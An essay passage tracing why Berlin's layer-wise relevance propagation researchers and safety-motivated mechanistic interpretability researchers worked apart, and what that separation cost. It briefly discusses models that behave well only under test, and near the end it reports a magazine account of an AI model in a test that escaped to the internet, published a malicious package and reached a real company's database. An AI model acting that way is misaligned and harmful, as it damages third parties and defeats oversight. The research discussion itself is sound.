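The two fears also overlap. Wang and colleagues list, among the benefits of understanding mechanisms, better predictions of how a model behaves on unfamiliar data and a way to find and fix its errors. Anyone looking for Clever Hans strategies wants the same things. A classifier that identifies horses by a tag and a capable system that behaves well only when it detects a test both get good results for reasons the results don't reveal. But a capable system might adapt to being examined, which the classifier can't do, so a method that finds the tag may fail on the capable system. The Berlin work on shortcuts does not test this.

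### Different models

LRP's ties to image networks and kernel machines, and safety researchers' interest in language models, don't explain the separation in the first years, because *Zoom In* is also about an image network. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that machine learning as a whole was then mostly about images. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main language conferences.

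The Berlin researchers had also worked on text. Arras and others applied LRP to text classifiers in 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list that paper among the early cases of language researchers borrowing methods from computer vision.

The explanation is much stronger for 2021 to 2023. Circuit researchers had moved to GPT-style models, and no implementation of LRP for a whole transformer existed until 2023.

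### The reputation of saliency maps

Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint two posts from 2024 in which Olah recalls why he introduced the word "mechanistic". He wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from other work of around 2018, "notably saliency maps". Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of such maps. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade people like this to take a second look.

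This is the best-documented explanation, because the person who made the choice has explained it. It covers LRP only indirectly, since Olah speaks of saliency maps in general, and Saphra and Wiegreffe place the 2015 LRP paper among the saliency methods of the time. Some of the doubts about saliency maps applied to LRP, since maps made with the positive rule hardly depend on the class. Others concerned problems that the LRP rules were designed to reduce, such as the noise in gradient maps.

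The Berlin researchers had contributed to these doubts themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers that added to the scepticism. Müller co-wrote the earliest, from 2016, which led to the PatternAttribution paper. Another of the seven, on the unreliability of saliency methods, appeared as a chapter in the book that Samek, Montavon and Müller edited in 2019. The Berlin researchers responded to the criticism by improving the maps and the tests, while Olah turned to a different research question.

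A few years later, researchers returned to saliency under a different name. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, is close to gradient times input, a saliency method. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that by then the field had given up its original aim of keeping its distance from saliency.

### Funders, forums and a name

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its results on blogs and forums, on Slack and Discord, and at invitation-only workshops, and rarely used academic venues. Some members argued against publishing at all, fearing that the results would help others build more dangerous systems.

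Safety-motivated interpretability also had different sources of money and recruits. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, have given it millions in grants. Since 2021 the training programme MATS, with support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, has brought in people with no background in machine learning. Student societies at elite universities discuss AI risk over free meals. The Berlin group relied on German ministries, Fraunhofer and university posts, and its members built careers on journal articles, conference papers and doctorates.

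Saphra and Wiegreffe described a split between this community and the older field of language-model interpretability, whose members publish at computational linguistics conferences. By their account, researchers in the older field were absent from the forums, and forum members may have taken that as a lack of interest, while many of those researchers didn't know the forums existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe did not study the Berlin group, but their explanation should apply to it too, since it had no more reason to read the forums.

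The word itself then helped to keep the groups apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

| Meaning | What it includes | Does LRP fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Not by itself, because a relevance score is not an experiment |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes, when it scores neurons |
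| Narrow cultural | Any work by members of the community | Not until joint papers began |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research on AI, especially on language models | Yes |

(The last column applies their definitions to LRP, which they do not do themselves.)

Under the third meaning, the label depends on who wrote a paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the researcher Jacob Andreas, who suspected that the difference was mainly one of "the authors' social network". Nanda's popular 2022 guide shows how hard it was to distinguish the field any other way. He said the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the technique.

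Newcomers learned the field's history from tutorials. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular ones often begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022. That is long after the main LRP papers and the work of Voita and colleagues.

The explanations differ in how directly anyone has documented them for LRP:

| Explanation | What documents show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Both sides stated their goals, in 2017, 2020 and 2021 | That different goals led circuit researchers to ignore LRP as a tool |
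| Different dangers | Circuit researchers often cite safety, and Berlin researchers cite trust and reliability | That this kept either side from reading the other |
| Different models | The dates of the first LRP rules for transformers | That researchers looked for such rules and found none |
| Saliency maps' reputation | Olah's own account | That he had LRP in mind |
| Funders, forums and the name | Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of language research | That Berlin stood in the same position |

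Olah's wish to escape the reputation of saliency maps and his different goal explain why the two groups started out separate in 2020. They explain less well why the groups were still separate in 2023, when circuit researchers were using gradients again and LRP had rules for transformers. By then, the more likely cause is that few people in either group read the other's papers.

### Whether the neglect was reasonable

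The indirect-object study shows that there were good reasons to do without LRP in 2022. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so removing each head in turn takes 144 runs on a batch of prompts. Because the model is small, these runs need little compute, and Wang and colleagues could measure the heads' effects directly instead of approximating them.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Some of these "backup heads", as they called them, had behaved quite differently before the removal. LRP explains the network as it ran on one input, so it can't show what a head would do if another head were missing.

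The interventions also had limits. The final circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found a gap as large as 87% of the original logit difference, so their explanation was incomplete. LRP might not have closed this gap, since it also has trouble with redundant parts.

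The doubts about LRP's theory and its most popular rule were also serious, so someone who had read the critics and wanted to catch a dangerous model would have had reason to look for another method.

LRP's patents and licence terms may also have put off researchers at companies, where much circuit research took place. This is a guess, and Olah does not mention it in his account.

### What the separation cost

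The clearest harm from this separation was a delay in fixing a problem with normalisation. Nanda reported in 2023 that attribution patching failed in the residual stream, partly because of normalisation. Ali and colleagues had already published a remedy, holding the divisor constant, in February 2022. About two years passed after Nanda's report before Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the remedy to patching and got much better estimates for the residual stream.

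The delay is odder because circuit researchers already had the main idea. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that layer normalisation, apart from dividing by the vector's size, is a fixed linear step that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. They treated the division as a number that rescales every path through the layer, and they also ran models with the attention patterns held at recorded values. Ali and colleagues independently published these two rules soon afterwards as CP-LRP. Elhage and colleagues had used them to split a model into paths, while Ali and colleagues used them to keep relevance from getting lost. It took until 2025 to see that the rules would also repair an approximation that circuit researchers used every day.

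Arora and colleagues score neurons using a linear stand-in for a transformer. The overlap is visible in their sources for it, as they cite Ali and colleagues together with a 2024 paper on transcoder circuits and Anthropic's circuit tracing.

Arora and colleagues also state in a footnote that they developed relevance patching at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. This is weaker evidence of wasted effort than the case of normalisation, because both teams already knew the LRP rules. Arora and colleagues cite three LRP papers for the rule that halves the gradient at a gate. Two teams often reach the same idea once its ingredients are well known. The timing suggests that relevance patching was easy to invent for anyone who knew both literatures, and few people did in 2022.

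The separation also deprived LRP researchers of a difficult case for attribution, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. It involves what they call an induction head, which lets a model continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another "A". At the position of "B", a head in an early layer stores the information that the previous token was "A". At the second "A", the induction head uses this information to attend to "B" and predict it again. The first "A" is essential, because without it the induction head would not attend to "B".

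If the induction head puts nearly all its attention on "B", the softmax is saturated and the gradient through it is close to zero. A gradient-based attribution then gives the relevance to "B" and almost none to the first "A". CP-LRP does the same, and so does AttnLRP when attention is this concentrated. Achtibat and colleagues considered the loss harmless because half the relevance still reaches the values, but in this case the lost half is what explains the prediction. Repeated patterns of this kind would make a simple test with a known answer.

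Both sides also had to work out separately how to remove part of a model or its input. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, because later parts of the model may rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. Samek and colleagues had faced the same problem in 2015, when they compared ways of replacing image patches. Wang and colleagues could have learned from that comparison that the choice of replacement matters, though not which average to use.

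Saphra and Wiegreffe report many such complaints from language researchers. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again" (probing means training a small classifier to read information from a network's activations). Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found a workshop series on the subject, complained that one paper ignored about five years of related work, including better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the split leads to duplicated research, but they don't measure how much, and nobody can say how fast the field would have moved without the split. Newcomers who had read less of the earlier work may also have tried things that specialists had given up on, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the new community with much of the field's growth and energy.

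### Contact since 2023

Several researchers from the two fields now work on the same methods. Neel Nanda co-wrote the 2021 framework, and Wang and colleagues thanked him for feedback in 2022. In 2025 he co-wrote the relevance patching paper with Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle of TU Berlin and BIFOLD. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the indirect-object paper, which cites no LRP work, and the paper by Arora and colleagues, which uses LRP's rule for gates.

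Test problems have also moved between the two fields. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their LRP method on the indirect-object task, using sentence templates based on those of Wang and colleagues. In their introduction, they describe explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability as two fields with a shared aim, the second more recent. They say research moved from heatmaps to concepts and circuits because models had become too complex for input explanations alone, and they don't mention a dispute about saliency maps.

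The Berlin groups have adopted tools and vocabulary from safety-motivated interpretability. In 2025 Dreyer and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, and they titled their paper introducing SemanticLens *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models*. HHI researchers have used LRP scores to prune language models and look for circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern among language researchers, who adopted the word "mechanistic" partly because it attracted students and funders. The Berlin researchers' motives are unknown, and the word does describe their recent work on neurons.

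Safety-motivated researchers have mostly borrowed techniques from the Berlin group. Arora and colleagues, Li and Subramani, and Yao and colleagues use relevance rules because these rules give good estimates with little compute. They have shown less interest in SpRAy, a Berlin method for finding suspicious groups among thousands of explanations.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found in 2024 that circuit researchers had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences but mostly stayed away from the specialised venues for interpreting language models. A 2023 workshop in that field held a panel on mechanistic interpretability to bring the groups together. Much of the funding still depends on people who worry about catastrophic risk, and some of them doubt that interpretability helps. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect some researchers and funding to disappear if that doubt spreads.

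The Berlin researchers' statements about safety have changed less than their methods. BIFOLD's anniversary article predicts that explanation will develop from a diagnostic tool into a "control mechanism", and calls this critical for the safe and responsible use of AI. Safety here means that a system reliably does what its makers intended, especially in high-stakes uses. The article does not discuss models that deceive the people who test them. Samek's 2026 lectures also present control as the goal, and many safety researchers would recognise that goal.

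Public debate in Germany has started to connect the two concerns more directly. In September 2026, 1E9 magazine's article *KI außer Kontrolle?* ("AI out of control?") presented explainable AI as a response to models that hack and deceive. It opens with a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company. The model found an unintended route to the internet and published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems downloaded it, and the model gained access to at least one company's database. Its written reasoning did not fully explain why it carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

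Celine Spannagl of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, who is not involved in the Berlin work, told the magazine that such cases make research on explanation urgent. The article then turns to skin-cancer classifiers that relied on rulers and pen marks, a very different problem from a rogue agent. LRP has helped to expose failures like those of the classifiers, but its tests on language models have so far covered mostly grammar, film reviews and short factual questions.
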